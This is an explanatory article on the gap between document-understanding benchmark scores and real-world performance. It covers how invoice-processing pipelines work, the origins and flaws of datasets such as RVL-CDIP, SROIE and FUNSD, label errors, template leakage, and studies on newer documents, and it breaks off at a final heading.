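# The gap between document benchmarks and production data

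## What do document benchmarks test, and what do deployed systems receive?

Document understanding is the automatic reading of documents such as invoices, forms and reports. A system takes in a file or an image and produces a category, a set of named values, or a transcript of the whole page, which other software can then use. Researchers compare these systems on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of documents with correct answers and a rule for scoring a system's output against those answers.

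A deployed system's production data are the documents it receives from the organisation that uses it, in the proportions in which they arrive. These may differ a good deal from the documents in a benchmark. *Advances in document understanding* (Tata, 2023) reports that at Google, models with strong scores on public benchmarks were much less accurate in real use.

### From invoice to database entry

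Invoices are a good example because so much business still depends on them. Šimsa, Šulc and colleagues (2023) wrote in *DocILE Benchmark for Document Information Localization and Extraction* that most communication between companies runs on invoices, orders, tax forms and the like. These pages are designed for human readers, but accounting software needs structured data, so traditionally a clerk typed the information into the software.

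A customer may receive an invoice as a PDF from the supplier's accounting program, a scan of a paper copy, or a phone photograph. The PDF is a born-digital document, meaning that software created it and nobody printed and scanned it. It often contains the text itself, while the scan and the photograph usually contain only pixels. *Design and Implementation of an OCR-Powered Pipeline for Table Extraction from Invoices* (Patel, 2025) lists further problems with physical invoices, namely skewed perspective, variable lighting, signatures, barcodes, staples and broken table lines.

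The system next extracts the characters. It can often copy them directly from a born-digital file. For an image, it runs an optical character recognition (OCR) engine, which converts the picture of the text into characters and records their positions. Each piece of text gets a bounding box, a rectangle whose coordinates mark its place on the page. The system now has a list of words with positions, but it has not yet identified which number is the amount due.

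The extraction step finds that number. A layout model, such as LayoutLMv3, takes the words and their positions and assigns labels such as invoice number, date and total. The list of goods is harder to extract because each description has to stay with its own quantity and price. A vision-language model (VLM) reads the page image and writes out the values without a separate OCR step. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes this as the promise of recent models for finance, healthcare and insurance. Some systems use both OCR and a VLM. *A Multistage Extraction Pipeline for Long Scanned Financial Documents* (2026), a study of the paperwork behind customer identity checks, combines them with image clean-up and a search for the relevant pages.

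Software can then test whether the items add up to the total, and a person may compare the extracted values with the page. That person needs to know where to look, so Skalický, Šimsa and colleagues want a system to return each value's location along with the value (*Business Document Information Extraction*, 2022). After these checks, the record goes into the finance system, the last stage of the design in *Automated Invoice Data Extraction* (2025).

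An error early in document processing carries through to the end. If the OCR engine misreads an amount as 1,260.00, even a flawless layout model will file the wrong amount. Benchmarks, however, usually test only one stage of the process and supply the output of the others. Tata lists high-quality OCR text among the requirements for a benchmark, so that differences between OCR engines don't affect comparisons between extraction models. The resulting score therefore measures extraction from clean text, which a company with photographed invoices has to produce itself.

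### Three tasks and six benchmarks

Page classification means assigning a page to one category, for example so that invoices go to the accounts department. The standard benchmark, RVL-CDIP, comes from *Evaluation of Deep Convolutional Nets for Document Image Classification and Retrieval* (Harley, Ufkes and Derpanis, 2015). It has 400,000 scanned page images from the records of lawsuits against American tobacco companies, with 25,000 in each of 16 categories such as letter, invoice and resume. The images come without text, so anyone testing a model that needs words must choose an OCR engine, as Larson and Leach (2026) point out in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*. The highest accuracy they list for the benchmark is 98.8%.

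Information extraction means finding the values of named fields, such as the total on a receipt. Four of the six benchmarks belong here.

FUNSD (Jaume, Ekenel and Thiran, 2019) is the smallest of them, with 199 annotated scanned forms, 149 for training and 50 for testing, at a low resolution of around 100 dots per inch. Each form comes with its words, their bounding boxes and a grouping of the words into entities, each labelled question, answer, header or other. On one form, "Registration No." is a question, "533" is an answer, and a link joins the two. Jaume and colleagues treat grouping, labelling and linking as separate tasks. When they tested labelling, they assumed that the grouping, word positions and text were already correct.

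The SROIE dataset comes from a 2019 competition. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *ICDAR2019 Competition on Scanned Receipt OCR and Information Extraction*, describe 1,000 scanned receipts, 600 for training and 400 for testing. The version used later has 626 training and 347 test receipts, according to *ICDAR 2023 Competition on Structured Text Extraction from Visually-Rich Document Images* (2023). A system must extract the company, date, address and total from each receipt. The organisers supplied transcripts with bounding boxes, but the transcripts contain small errors. To compare results fairly with the published leaderboard, *Improving Information Extraction on Business Documents with Specific Pre-Training Tasks* (2023) used a manually corrected version, so that the expected answer occurs in the input. Nearly all the corrections were to spaces and commas. No one makes such corrections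 for a live system, because that would require knowing the answer beforehand.

Park, Shin and colleagues (2019) collected more than 11,000 Indonesian receipts from shops and restaurants for *CORD*. They released 1,000 of them with text and boxes, split into 800 for training, 100 for development and 100 for testing. The labels are much finer than SROIE's, covering 30 fields, down to the unit price of a single dish. The release leaves out the store and payment fields for legal reasons, so a model can get a perfect score on CORD without identifying the shop.

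*DocVQA* (Mathew, Karatzas and Jawahar, 2020) uses questions instead of field names. It contains 50,000 questions about 12,767 page images, typically asking for a date, a title or a total. Annotators had to copy each answer word for word from the page. Skalický and colleagues note that extraction can also be framed as questions, though a company that processes invoices generally knows in advance which fields it wants and has little use for free-form questions.

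The third task, document parsing, converts a whole page into structured text, with its tables, formulas and reading order. Companies and researchers use it to prepare documents for search or for a large language model. *OmniDocBench* (Ouyang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of 981 PDF pages of nine types, including academic papers, newspapers and handwritten notes. It compared vision-language models with pipeline tools, which hand each part of the page to a specialised program. In EvalScope's packaged version, also titled *OmniDocBench*, the model receives an image of a PDF page and returns Markdown, a plain-text notation for headings and tables. The benchmark had grown to 1,651 pages of ten types by version 1.6, and the best overall score in *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026) is 96.58 out of 100.

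The table compares the six tests with the path of the invoice. The last column lists work that each test usually leaves out but a production system still has to do.

| Benchmark | Input | Required output | Work left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| RVL-CDIP | Page image | One of 16 categories | Extracting any values |
| FUNSD | Form image, words, boxes, often the grouping | Labels and links | OCR, grouping, matching questions to database fields |
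| SROIE | Receipt image, usually with the supplied text | Four values | OCR, list of goods |
| CORD | Receipt image, text, boxes | Values for up to 30 fields | OCR, merchant's name |
| DocVQA | Page image and a question | Short answer | Filling a fixed set of fields |
| OmniDocBench | Page image | Whole page as structured text | Picking out the values a business needs |

All six benchmarks also work one image at a time, so none of them tests multi-page documents, such as a four-page invoice with the total on the last page.

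### How production data can differ

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. It comes in three forms, each of which calls for a different response.

Most obviously, the inputs may look different. Skalický and colleagues note that many documents in the archive behind several public datasets are old and typewritten, which they call a shift from today's documents. Photographing an invoice with a phone also changes the pixels, and perhaps the OCR text, even though the total and the answer a person would give stay the same. Only a test on the new kind of page can show how much these changes affect accuracy.

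The proportions of each document type may also differ, even if every page looks familiar. Harley and colleagues drew exactly 25,000 images for each category, but few mailrooms are likely to receive as many resumes as invoices. Suppose a classifier gets 99% of invoices and 80% of letters right. On a benchmark with equal numbers of both, its accuracy is 89.5%. In an accounts department where nine pages in ten are invoices and the rest are letters, it reaches 97.1%. In a complaints office where those proportions are reversed, it drops to 81.9%. Anyone who knows the accuracy for each category can calculate the overall accuracy for their own mix of documents.

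Proportions also matter within a single document type. Many invoices share a template, such as the fixed page design of one company's invoices. Šimsa and colleagues built the test set of DocILE, a benchmark of invoice-like documents, so that a quarter of it has layouts absent from the training data. A company with the same few suppliers every month will see a smaller share of new layouts, while one that keeps adding suppliers may see a larger share.

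Finally, a benchmark's labels may not mean what a company's labels mean. Tata gives the example of a receipt with one field for the total and another for the total before tax. If the tax is zero, both fields hold the same number, and a model trained on data that marks both as the total learns the wrong rule. Suppose the benchmark's "total" includes tax and a company's database wants the amount without it. A model can read every character correctly and still fill the field wrongly on each taxed invoice. Classification has the same problem. Many images in RVL-CDIP originally had several tags, but Harley and colleagues gave each image one category, and Larson and Leach found no published definitions of the categories. A user therefore can't easily tell whether the benchmark's "form" is the same thing as their own. Better scans would not fix this, so somebody has to write down what the labels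 mean and perhaps label the documents again.

Production documents can be harder or easier than those in a benchmark. Mathew and colleagues picked the pages of DocVQA by hand and tried to avoid poor image quality, so an unsorted pile of scans could well be harder. The forms in FUNSD, however, have around 100 dots per inch, while the open-source OCR engine Tesseract needs at least 300, according to Jaume and colleagues. A company whose invoices are all born-digital, with the text in the file, has an easier job than reading those forms.

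### Scores and rankings

For classification the usual score is accuracy, the share of pages with the right category. Extraction needs a little more, because a system can both miss values and invent them. Take an invoice with five fields. A system returns four values, and three of them are correct. Its precision, the share of returned values that are correct, is 75%. Its recall, the share of the five wanted values that it found, is 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

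F1 = 2 × 75 × 60 / (75 + 60) = 66.7

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays close to the lower of the two. If a system returns only one of five values, and that value is correct, its precision is 100% and its recall is 20%. The ordinary average would be 60%, but the F1 is only 33.3%.

Benchmarks define a correct answer differently. SROIE counts an extracted value as correct only if both its text and its field match the reference. Under that rule, reading 1,250.00 as 1,260.00 is an error, and so is leaving a comma out of an address.

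Parsing produces long texts that are unlikely to match the reference exactly, so benchmarks measure how close the output comes. The edit distance between two strings is the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. Dividing it by the length of the longer string gives the normalised edit distance, where 0 is a perfect match. If a parser reads an amount due of 1,250.00 as 1,260.00, one character out of eight is wrong, so the distance is 0.125. If that is the only error on a page of 2,000 characters, the customer pays ten too much, but the distance for the page is only 0.0005, which is almost perfect.

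OmniDocBench's overall score is an average of three scores, for text, formulas and tables. The text score is based on normalised edit distance.

Whichever score one uses, there are two separate questions about production data: whether the models' scores hold, and whether the best model on the benchmark is still the best. Suppose two models score 95 and 90 on a benchmark. If they score 75 and 70 on a company's invoices, the benchmark scores were far too optimistic, but the benchmark still picked the right model. If they score 91 and 94 instead, the benchmark scores were roughly right, but the benchmark picked the wrong model. A manager needs the score to decide how many people to hire for manual checks, but can choose between two products using only the ranking. Rankings can change easily when the leading models are close together. On RVL-CDIP, the three highest accuracies in Larson and Leach's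 list are 98.8%, 97.7% and 97.2%, so the top two models would swap places if a shift in the data lowered the first model's accuracy by two points more than the second's.

*RankShift* (Afolabi and Lee, 2026) uses Kendall's tau to measure how far two rankings agree. Tau is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to -1 for a complete reversal, with 0 for unrelated rankings.

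Let a benchmark rank four models ABCD, and let production data rank them BACD. Four models form six pairs. Five of these keep their order and one, A and B, is reversed:

tau = (5 - 1) / 6 = 0.67

When there are no ties, the share of reversed pairs is (1 - tau)/2, here one pair in six. This share is often easier to interpret than tau. Afolabi and Lee compare 16 models, which form 120 pairs, so a tau of 0.5 would mean that 30 pairs were reversed.

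Tau gives every pair equal weight, wherever it falls in the ranking. If production data gave ABDC, swapping the bottom two models, tau would again be 0.67, but a buyer who had chosen the benchmark's winner would still have the best model. Afolabi and Lee therefore also report the share of the top few places that a different model holds on production data. For first place alone, that share is 1 for BACD and 0 for ABDC.

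## Where do the benchmark documents come from, and do models trained on them work on other documents?

Three of the six benchmarks use pages from documents that American companies, mainly tobacco companies, had to hand over in lawsuits. RVL-CDIP comes entirely from one such archive, IIT-CDIP, which holds about seven million documents. Larson and Leach date these documents from roughly the 1950s to 2006, and nearly all are scans of paper. The archive served as legal evidence, and nobody selected its contents for machine learning.

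FUNSD is a small part of RVL-CDIP. Jaume and colleagues looked through all 25,000 images in the form category, removed those that were unreadable or resembled each other, and had 3,200 left. They drew 199 of these at random. They conceded that forms differ widely between industries, as a medical report does from a tax form, and that they could not be sure their sample was varied enough for a system that works on forms in general. They also noted that most of the text in FUNSD is machine-printed, while many real forms are filled in by hand. The handwriting in FUNSD is mainly signatures and dates.

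DocVQA covers a wider range of documents. Mathew and colleagues took them from the Industry Documents Library of the University of California, San Francisco, which covers the tobacco, food, drug, fossil fuel and chemical industries. The 6,071 documents date from 1900 to 2018, though most are from 1960 to 2000, and a few contain born-digital text. Most scans in the library had been converted to pure black and white, which damaged the image quality. The food and nutrition collections had more unconverted pages, so they took many from there.

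The other three benchmarks have different origins, namely receipts for SROIE and CORD and assorted PDF pages for OmniDocBench.

### What selection leaves out

Every benchmark has to leave pages out, and the effect on scores depends on the reason. Dropping illegible pages makes a test easier than the collection it came from, while dropping similar pages can make it harder, because an office that gets the same form every day can learn that form. FUNSD excluded both kinds of page, which removed about seven in eight forms before the random draw. Huang and colleagues were less strict with SROIE, which includes folded receipts, poor paper and ink, and scanner distortion.

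Most images in RVL-CDIP are the first page of a document, where the letterhead or title usually is, so a classifier tested on them rarely has to identify a document from a later page. Harley and colleagues chose the categories partly because each had at least 25,000 examples in the archive, so a type of document that tobacco companies seldom filed has no category, however common it is elsewhere. For DocVQA, Mathew and colleagues preferred pages with tables, forms, lists and figures to pages of plain text.

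Privacy also affects what the benchmarks contain. SROIE's organisers blurred some names, addresses and contact numbers, and CORD leaves out the shop's details. Nobody had removed such details from RVL-CDIP, and Larson and Leach found sensitive personal data on 15,956 of its pages, including 2,342 US Social Security numbers. They replaced the data with invented values before running their experiments. Privacy probably also explains why researchers rely so heavily on court archives, since few companies would voluntarily publish their personnel files and invoices.

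As a result, the evidence is narrow. Larson and Leach surveyed 34 papers that report results on RVL-CDIP, and 23 of them tested classification on no other dataset. Another six added only a smaller dataset from the same archive. Of the remaining five, two used private collections and three used American tax forms from 1988, on which accuracy is already 99.99% to 100%. In 22 of the 34 papers, the models were also pre-trained on documents from the tobacco archive, so they learned general patterns from these pages before they learned the categories. Much of this literature therefore doesn't show how well a classifier handles recent documents, such as an invoice from last week.

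### A test on newer documents

To test whether models trained on RVL-CDIP work on other documents, Larson, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Performance on Document Image Classifiers*, collected RVL-CDIP-N, a set of 1,002 pages that fit RVL-CDIP's categories but come from outside its archive. DocumentCloud, a public repository with many government and legal documents released under freedom-of-information laws, supplied 877 of the pages. The other 125 came from Google and Bing searches. The researchers estimate that about 65% of the DocumentCloud material and 95% of the search results are born-digital.

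The researchers studied many examples from each RVL-CDIP category, then searched for PDF files of the same kind and kept only clear-cut cases. They followed the benchmark's conventions where they could. For example, they labelled handwritten letters "handwritten" rather than "letter", and they used only the first page of each file, converted to greyscale and scaled to 1,000 pixels on its longer side. The set covers 12 of the 16 categories because they could not find enough recent advertisements, file folders, presentations or scientific reports. The categories are uneven in size, with 184 resumes and 176 handwritten pages but only 57 invoices and 33 emails.

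Larson and Leach tested 25 models on these pages in 2026, and the table shows ten of them. Seven were trained on RVL-CDIP. The other three are zero-shot models, which are given only the category names and must choose one. Accuracies are percentages, and the last column shows the accuracy of models that the researchers retrained after correcting the benchmark's labels.

| Model | Reads | Trained on RVL-CDIP | RVL-CDIP test | RVL-CDIP-N | Change in points | RVL-CDIP-N, corrected training labels |
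|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Image | Yes | 89.3 | 61.4 | -27.9 | 73.1 |
| DiT | Image | Yes | 92.8 | 71.2 | -21.6 | 86.9 |
| Donut | Image | Yes | 95.2 | 78.9 | -16.3 | not retrained |
| BERT | Text | Yes | 92.3 | 86.6 | -5.7 | 91.7 |
| RoBERTa | Text | Yes | 92.5 | 88.8 | -3.7 | 92.5 |
| LayoutLM | Text, positions | Yes | 93.4 | 91.0 | -2.4 | 96.7 |
| LayoutLMv3 | Text, positions, image | Yes | 94.8 | 83.7 | -11.1 | 97.2 |
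| Llama 4 Maverick | Text | No | 67.6 | 87.8 | +20.2 | not retrained |
| SigLIP 2 | Image | No | 54.0 | 93.1 | +39.1 | not retrained |
| Jev 1.13 | Image | No | 72.1 | 95.4 | +23.3 | not retrained |

The seven image models that Larson and Leach trained themselves, from AlexNet to the more recent DiT, lose between 21.6 and 27.9 points. BERT and RoBERTa, which read only the OCR text, and LayoutLM, which also gets the position of each word, lose between 2.4 and 5.7. This makes sense because an invoice from 2020 differs from one from 1975 in typeface, paper and design, but still has the word "invoice" on it and a total near the bottom. LayoutLMv3, which uses the page image as well as the text, falls between the two groups.

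All the text in this test came from one commercial OCR engine, Amazon Textract. In the 2022 study, LayoutLMv2 used text from the free engine Tesseract and got only 55.6% of the new pages right. The small losses of the text models may therefore depend on good OCR, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different versions of the model.

The ranking changes too. Among the study's 15 models trained on RVL-CDIP, Kendall's tau between accuracy on the benchmark and on the new pages is 0.48, which means that about a quarter of model pairs switch order. Donut, the best of the 15 on the benchmark, comes seventh on the new pages. With the ten zero-shot models included, tau drops to -0.09, so the benchmark's ranking is about as useful as a random one for choosing among all 25 models.

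### Why DiT and SigLIP 2 change places

DiT beats SigLIP 2 on the benchmark, 92.8% to 54.0%, but loses on the newer pages, 71.2% to 93.1%. As a forecast of performance on the newer pages, the benchmark score is 21.6 percentage points too high for DiT and 39.1 points too low for SigLIP 2.

DiT had several advantages on the benchmark. Its makers pre-trained it on the tobacco archive, and Larson and Leach then trained it on 320,000 pages from the same archive, which also supplied the test pages. Some test pages are near-copies of training pages, and most carry a stamped code that is a clue to the category. Wrong labels can also help a trained model, because the original benchmark counts an answer as correct if it matches the wrong label. When Larson and Leach corrected the labels of 1,166 test pages, LayoutLMv3, which was trained on the old labels, gave the old label for 75.8% of them and the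 corrected one for 15.7%.

In 2022, Larson and colleagues added artificial scanner noise to the new pages to test whether the models did worse on them because they lacked the dirt and blur of old scans. If so, accuracy should have risen. Instead, the accuracy of a ready-made version of DiT fell from 78.6% to 70.6%, and that of the other five models changed by less than two points in either direction. The artificial noise may not look enough like real dirt and blur, but the experiment suggests that the design of newer pages causes more of the trouble than their cleanness.

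SigLIP 2 has the opposite problem. It compares the page with sixteen captions, such as "This is a photo of a letter document", and picks the best match, so it relies on the ordinary meaning of each category name. RVL-CDIP often uses these names differently. Its budgets include cheques and requests for campaign contributions, and its presentations include press releases. A model with thousands of training examples can learn these uses, but SigLIP 2 can't get them from the captions.

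Larson and Leach measured how much such knowledge helps by giving four language models definitions of the categories. When the definitions described what RVL-CDIP actually contains, Llama 4 Maverick gained 6.2 points on the benchmark but only 0.5 on the new pages. Qwen 3 32B gained 1.3 points on the benchmark and lost 3.8 on the new pages. Ordinary dictionary definitions did almost nothing for Llama on the benchmark, so its gain came from knowing what the archive contains, not from the longer prompt.

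Wrong labels also lower SigLIP 2's accuracy, but not by much. It rises from 54.0% to 58.8% when pages with wrong or doubtful labels are removed, and to 60.5% on a version of the test with corrected labels, no detected copies and no codes. Even then, the gap between the benchmark and the new pages is more than 30 points.

Part of this remaining difference must come from the new pages being easier. They are all clear-cut examples, and four categories are missing, including file folders, some of which a person could mistake for blank pages. So the 93.1% is probably too high for an unsorted mailroom. No experiment in the study separates this effect from the effect of the strange category definitions.

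The mix of pages also affects the gap between the models. If every category counts equally, regardless of its number of pages, DiT reaches 76.6% on the new set and SigLIP 2 reaches 89.5%. This cuts SigLIP 2's lead from 21.9 points to 12.9.

With 1,002 pages, chance can move an accuracy of 90% by nearly two points either way. That is much smaller than the gap between DiT and SigLIP 2, but it makes the ranking of models with similar scores uncertain. Results for single categories are much less reliable, since a single email changes the accuracy on emails by three points.

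The origin of the pages is a bigger worry for a business. Researchers picked them by hand from documents that were posted on the web or released by a government office. A company's incoming mail contains supplier invoices that never appear online, photographs, and pages that fit two categories at once. RVL-CDIP-N shows that a model can do much worse on newer documents than its benchmark score suggests, but a company can't use those results to determine the model's accuracy on its own mail.

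### How much of the loss comes from wrong labels

About one label in ten in RVL-CDIP is wrong. Training on these labels seems to hurt models modestly on the benchmark itself but much more on the newer pages. When Larson and Leach correct the labels for both training and testing, LayoutLMv3's score on the benchmark rises from 94.8% to 97.5%. On the newer pages, training on the corrected labels raises its score from 83.7% to 97.2%.

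Nearly all of that gain comes from handwriting. Larson and Leach trained LayoutLMv3 three times on the original labels, and the models recognised only 16% to 31% of the 176 handwritten pages in the new set. With corrected labels, LayoutLMv3 recognised 93%. That is 109 to 136 more pages, or 11 to 14 points of overall accuracy. Handwriting makes up 17.6% of RVL-CDIP-N but only 6.25% of RVL-CDIP, so errors on handwritten pages lower overall accuracy almost three times as much on the new set. When every category is weighted equally, LayoutLMv3 improves from 90.0% to 97.2%, about half the gain.

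The study doesn't settle why the original labels did so much damage here. Models trained on the original labels mostly mistook handwritten pages for letters, memos, presentations or scientific reports. The label review had found handwritten pages under these same labels, including 449 labelled as scientific reports and 272 as letters. This may partly explain the errors, but these pages are few compared with the roughly 20,000 training pages labelled as handwritten.

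The image models improve by 10.0 to 15.7 points on the new pages but still score lower there than on the corrected benchmark. DiT reaches 86.9%, against 95.9% on the benchmark, so 9.0 points of its original 21.6-point loss remain. The gap is 19.7 points for AlexNet and at most 0.3 for LayoutLM and LayoutLMv3. Wrong labels thus seem to explain almost all of the two layout models' loss and a good part of DiT's. The rest is probably due to the unfamiliar look of the pages.

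These gains may be somewhat inflated. Larson and Leach had to write their own definitions of the categories, which they used to correct the training labels, and the labels of the new pages follow the same definitions. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the training and test data now sharing a definition of a memo, for example. A company that defines memos differently would not get that part of the benefit. The improvement on handwriting is less doubtful, since people seldom disagree about whether a page is handwritten.

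Clean labels also made a much simpler method competitive. A linear classifier using weighted word counts and image features from SigLIP, the predecessor of SigLIP 2, reached 97.3% on the new pages, matching LayoutLMv3. Someone with a modest number of well-labelled documents might try this before training a larger model.

### Pages of no known type

A deployed classifier also receives pages that fit none of the known categories, and it should pass these on to a person. RVL-CDIP-O tests this with documents such as court filings, instruction guides, sheet music and schedules, collected from the same two sources as RVL-CDIP-N. The 2022 study had 3,415 of these documents, and the 2026 study uses 2,915.

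Most classifiers have no "other" category, but they produce a probability for each category they were trained on. A company can use the highest probability as a measure of confidence and set aside every page that falls below some threshold. Whether this works depends on how well confidence separates pages that belong to those categories from pages that don't. The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a random page from the first group gets a higher confidence than a random page from the second. Perfect separation gives 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

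When the known pages come from the RVL-CDIP test set, five older image models, including AlexNet, separate them fairly well from pages of no known type, with AUCs between 0.84 and 0.89. When the known pages come from RVL-CDIP-N, the same models drop to between 0.60 and 0.66, not far above guessing. BERT hardly changes, going from 0.86 to 0.84. Larson and Leach conclude that the image models assign high confidence to pages that look like old scans. This happens to give the right result in the first comparison, because the pages of no known type are newer and look different. In the second, both groups look new, so appearance no longer helps. SigLIP 2, which was not trained on the old scans, improves from 0.67 to 0.92.

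Only the second comparison resembles an office that receives present-day documents, and even the better models are not good enough for such an office. Suppose a company sets the threshold to accept 95% of the pages of known types in RVL-CDIP-N. The best of the 13 trained models in this comparison then also accepts 59.5% of the pages in RVL-CDIP-O, which are of no known type. If 100 of 1,000 incoming pages were of no known type, that model would wrongly file about 60 of them and send 45 of the other 900 to a person. SigLIP 2 would wrongly file 37 of the 100.

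Correcting the training labels helps somewhat. With one confidence measure, LayoutLMv3 fails to reject 47.9% of the unknown pages after the correction, down from 74.1%. But models trained on the corrected labels are on average more confident about the unknown pages too, which Larson and Leach take as a sign that the models have not learned to reject pages they can't classify.

A prompt can give a language model "none of the above" as an extra option. Larson and Leach tried this with three prompts. Qwen 3 32B rejected between 51% and 64% of the pages that belonged to no category, while Llama 4 Maverick, which had classified the newer pages more accurately, rejected at most 8%. Larson and Leach did not measure how often the models rejected pages that did belong to a category, so Qwen's higher rate may partly reflect a tendency to reject pages of every kind.

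## How much do repeated templates and copied pages raise the scores?

A benchmark score can be too high even for documents from the same source if the test set contains pages that closely resemble the training pages. This happens easily when researchers divide one collection at random. Suppose a shop contributed five receipts to SROIE, where about 36% of the receipts are in the test set. If one of the five is in the test set, the chance that the model trained on at least one of the other four is about 98% (1 − 0.36⁴). If the shop contributed only two receipts, the chance that the model trained on the other one is still 64%.

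If receipts from the same shop appear in both the training and test sets, a model can get the right answer by remembering the shop. The total is usually in about the same place on a shop's receipts, so a layout model can learn that position without learning to tell a total from a subtotal in an unfamiliar layout. It doesn't even need the position for two of SROIE's four fields, the company name and address, because they are the same on every receipt from the shop.

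### SROIE and FUNSD without shared templates

Laatiri, Ratnamogan and colleagues at the bank BNP Paribas measured the effect of repeated templates in *Information Redundancy and Biases in Public Document Information Extraction Benchmarks* (2023). They treated all receipts from one business as having the same template. The largest group had 76 receipts, and 75% of SROIE's official test receipts shared a template with a training receipt.

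One study found that 8 of the 50 test forms in FUNSD, or 16%, shared a template with a training form. It grouped two forms under one template if they shared at least 70% of the printed questions on the longer form. A hospital application filled in by two patients would count as one template.

They then made new training and test sets so that no template appeared in both, and trained 14 models on both the original and the new split. The table shows F1 scores for seven of these models. All seven except BERT and RoBERTa use word positions as well as text.

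| Model | SROIE, official | SROIE, regrouped | FUNSD, official | FUNSD, regrouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayoutLMv2 large | 96.6 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 90.1 |
| LayoutLMv2 base | 96.1 | 87.9 | 88.1 | 88.6 |
| LayoutLMv3 large | 95.9 | 88.5 | 89.8 | 89.9 |
| LiLT | 95.4 | 89.4 | 87.4 | 84.8 |
| RoBERTa large | 95.0 | 87.9 | 82.4 | 80.3 |
| LayoutLM large | 94.7 | 84.8 | 84.3 | 86.0 |
| BERT large | 93.7 | 81.2 | 61.0 | 55.9 |

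On SROIE, the mean F1 of all 14 models falls from 94.34 to 85.60, so the share of errors more than doubles. Every model loses at least six points, and the small version of BERT loses more than eleven. These means agree with the full table of results to within 0.1, unlike the 96.38 and 88 that Laatiri and colleagues give in their conclusion.

The order of the models also changes. LiLT, which processes text and positions in separate parts of the network, goes from fourth place to first. Of the 91 pairs of models, 15 switch places, which gives a Kendall's tau of about 0.66. But this is weak evidence that LiLT is the best model for new receipts, because the models in second to seventh place are within 0.7 points of each other, and on the regrouped FUNSD LiLT drops from fifth to eighth. The results better support the conclusion that a one-point lead on the official SROIE test is a poor guide to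 which model reads an unknown shop's receipts best.

Regrouping the forms hardly changes scores on FUNSD. The eight models that use positions keep their average score, and the six that use only text lose just under four points. A small change is expected because so few templates are shared. Even if a model did ten points worse on the eight affected forms, its overall score would fall by only about 1.6 points. FUNSD's box coordinates can also reveal the labels, and regrouping the forms doesn't fix that.

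The regrouped test sets contain different documents from the official ones, and Laatiri and colleagues drew only one new test set for each benchmark. Some of the 8.7-point drop on SROIE could therefore occur because the new test set happens to contain harder receipts than the official one.

### A benchmark with separate tests for old and new templates

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *VRDU*, built a benchmark in which the division by template is part of the design. They set five requirements for a benchmark that resembles business use:

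- The fields should be of several types, such as dates, prices and addresses, and some should repeat, like the items on an invoice.
- The pages should have complex layouts, with tables and several columns.
- The collection should contain different templates and test models on new ones.
- All models should receive the same high-quality OCR text.
- The labels should mark the exact words on the page, not only give the value.

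They judge that FUNSD meets every requirement except the first, CORD lacks varied templates and good OCR, and SROIE meets only the second. They justify the third requirement with the example of a company that takes on a new supplier. A model that has memorised the existing suppliers' invoices is likely to fail on invoices from the new supplier.

VRDU consists of 641 forms for buying political advertisements and 1,915 forms on which foreign agents register with the US government. The registration forms use three templates, and a system must find six fields, such as the date and the signer's name. Wang and colleagues test systems on these forms in three ways. In the first, all training and test documents have the same template. In the second, both sets contain the same mixture of templates. In the third, the model trains on two templates and is tested on the remaining one. Each test set has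 300 documents, and the training sets have 10, 50, 100 or 200.

The table shows F1 on the registration forms for LayoutLMv3 and for FormNet, a layout model that links neighbouring words in a graph.

| Training documents | FormNet, one template | FormNet, mixed | FormNet, unseen | LayoutLMv3, one template | LayoutLMv3, mixed | LayoutLMv3, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74.2 | 63.6 | 50.5 | 72.5 | 60.7 | 21.2 |
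| 50 | 89.4 | 85.4 | 68.3 | 87.2 | 81.4 | 47.9 |
| 100 | 90.9 | 88.1 | 72.6 | 89.2 | 87.3 | 57.7 |
| 200 | 92.1 | 90.5 | 77.3 | 90.9 | 89.8 | 62.6 |

With 200 training documents, FormNet scores 13.2 points lower on an unseen template than on the mixture, and LayoutLMv3 scores 27.2 points lower. Adding documents from the old templates helps, but much less than adding documents from the right one. FormNet scores 85.4 after training on 50 documents from the mixture, but only 77.3 after training on 200 from two other templates. Labelling 50 documents takes about five hours at six minutes each, which Wang and colleagues give as a deliberately low estimate. That may well be worthwhile for a large new supplier.

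The ranking of models again depends on the test. Of the four models tested, LayoutLMv3 comes second on the mixture with 200 training documents and last on the unseen template.

The advertisement forms show almost no such gap. With 200 training documents, the four models lose between 0.2 and 0.7 points on unseen templates. These forms have many templates with only a few documents each, so a model has little chance to memorise any of them. The large losses on the registration forms may therefore be typical of training on only two templates, and a company with invoices from hundreds of suppliers would probably see smaller losses.

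General-purpose language models depend much less on having seen the template. *LMDX* (2023) describes giving a language model the text of a page with coordinates after each line. Google's PaLM 2-S, trained this way on 200 registration forms, scored 94.0 on a known template and 90.2 on an unseen one, while LayoutLMv2 fell from 91.4 to 72.0. Gemini Pro, which was not fine-tuned on these forms, scored 76.8 and 77.2. The distinction between known and unseen templates makes no difference for such a model, since all of them are new to it unless these public forms were in its general training data.

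In *Problem Solved?*, Colakoglu, Solmaz and Fürst (2025) found a similar contrast on the registration forms. Their LayoutLMv3 dropped from 60.3 to 19.4 on unseen templates, while GPT-4o, reading page images, went from 90.2 to 89.7. The comparison may be unfair to LayoutLMv3, whose 60.3 on a known template is lower than Wang and colleagues got with only ten training documents, but GPT-4o's stability doesn't depend on how well LayoutLMv3 was trained.

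Repeated templates also seem to raise scores on Spanish electricity bills. Gómez and Sánchez (2026), in *Information Extraction from Electricity Invoices with General-Purpose Large Language Models*, cite an older classifier whose precision was 91.9% on the templates it had trained on and 67.2% on a new one. They gave Gemini 1.5 Pro three sample bills, and it reached 95.2% precision on bills with visibly different designs. The two tests used different templates, and the bills are synthetic, so the gap between the methods is only approximate.

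Templates still affect such models' scores because some are harder to read than others. Without any sample bills, Gemini's precision was 86.9% on the easiest template and 77.7% on the hardest, whose dense columns converted poorly from PDF to text. A company that uses a general-purpose model should worry more about how difficult a template is than about whether it is new.

### Copied pages in RVL-CDIP

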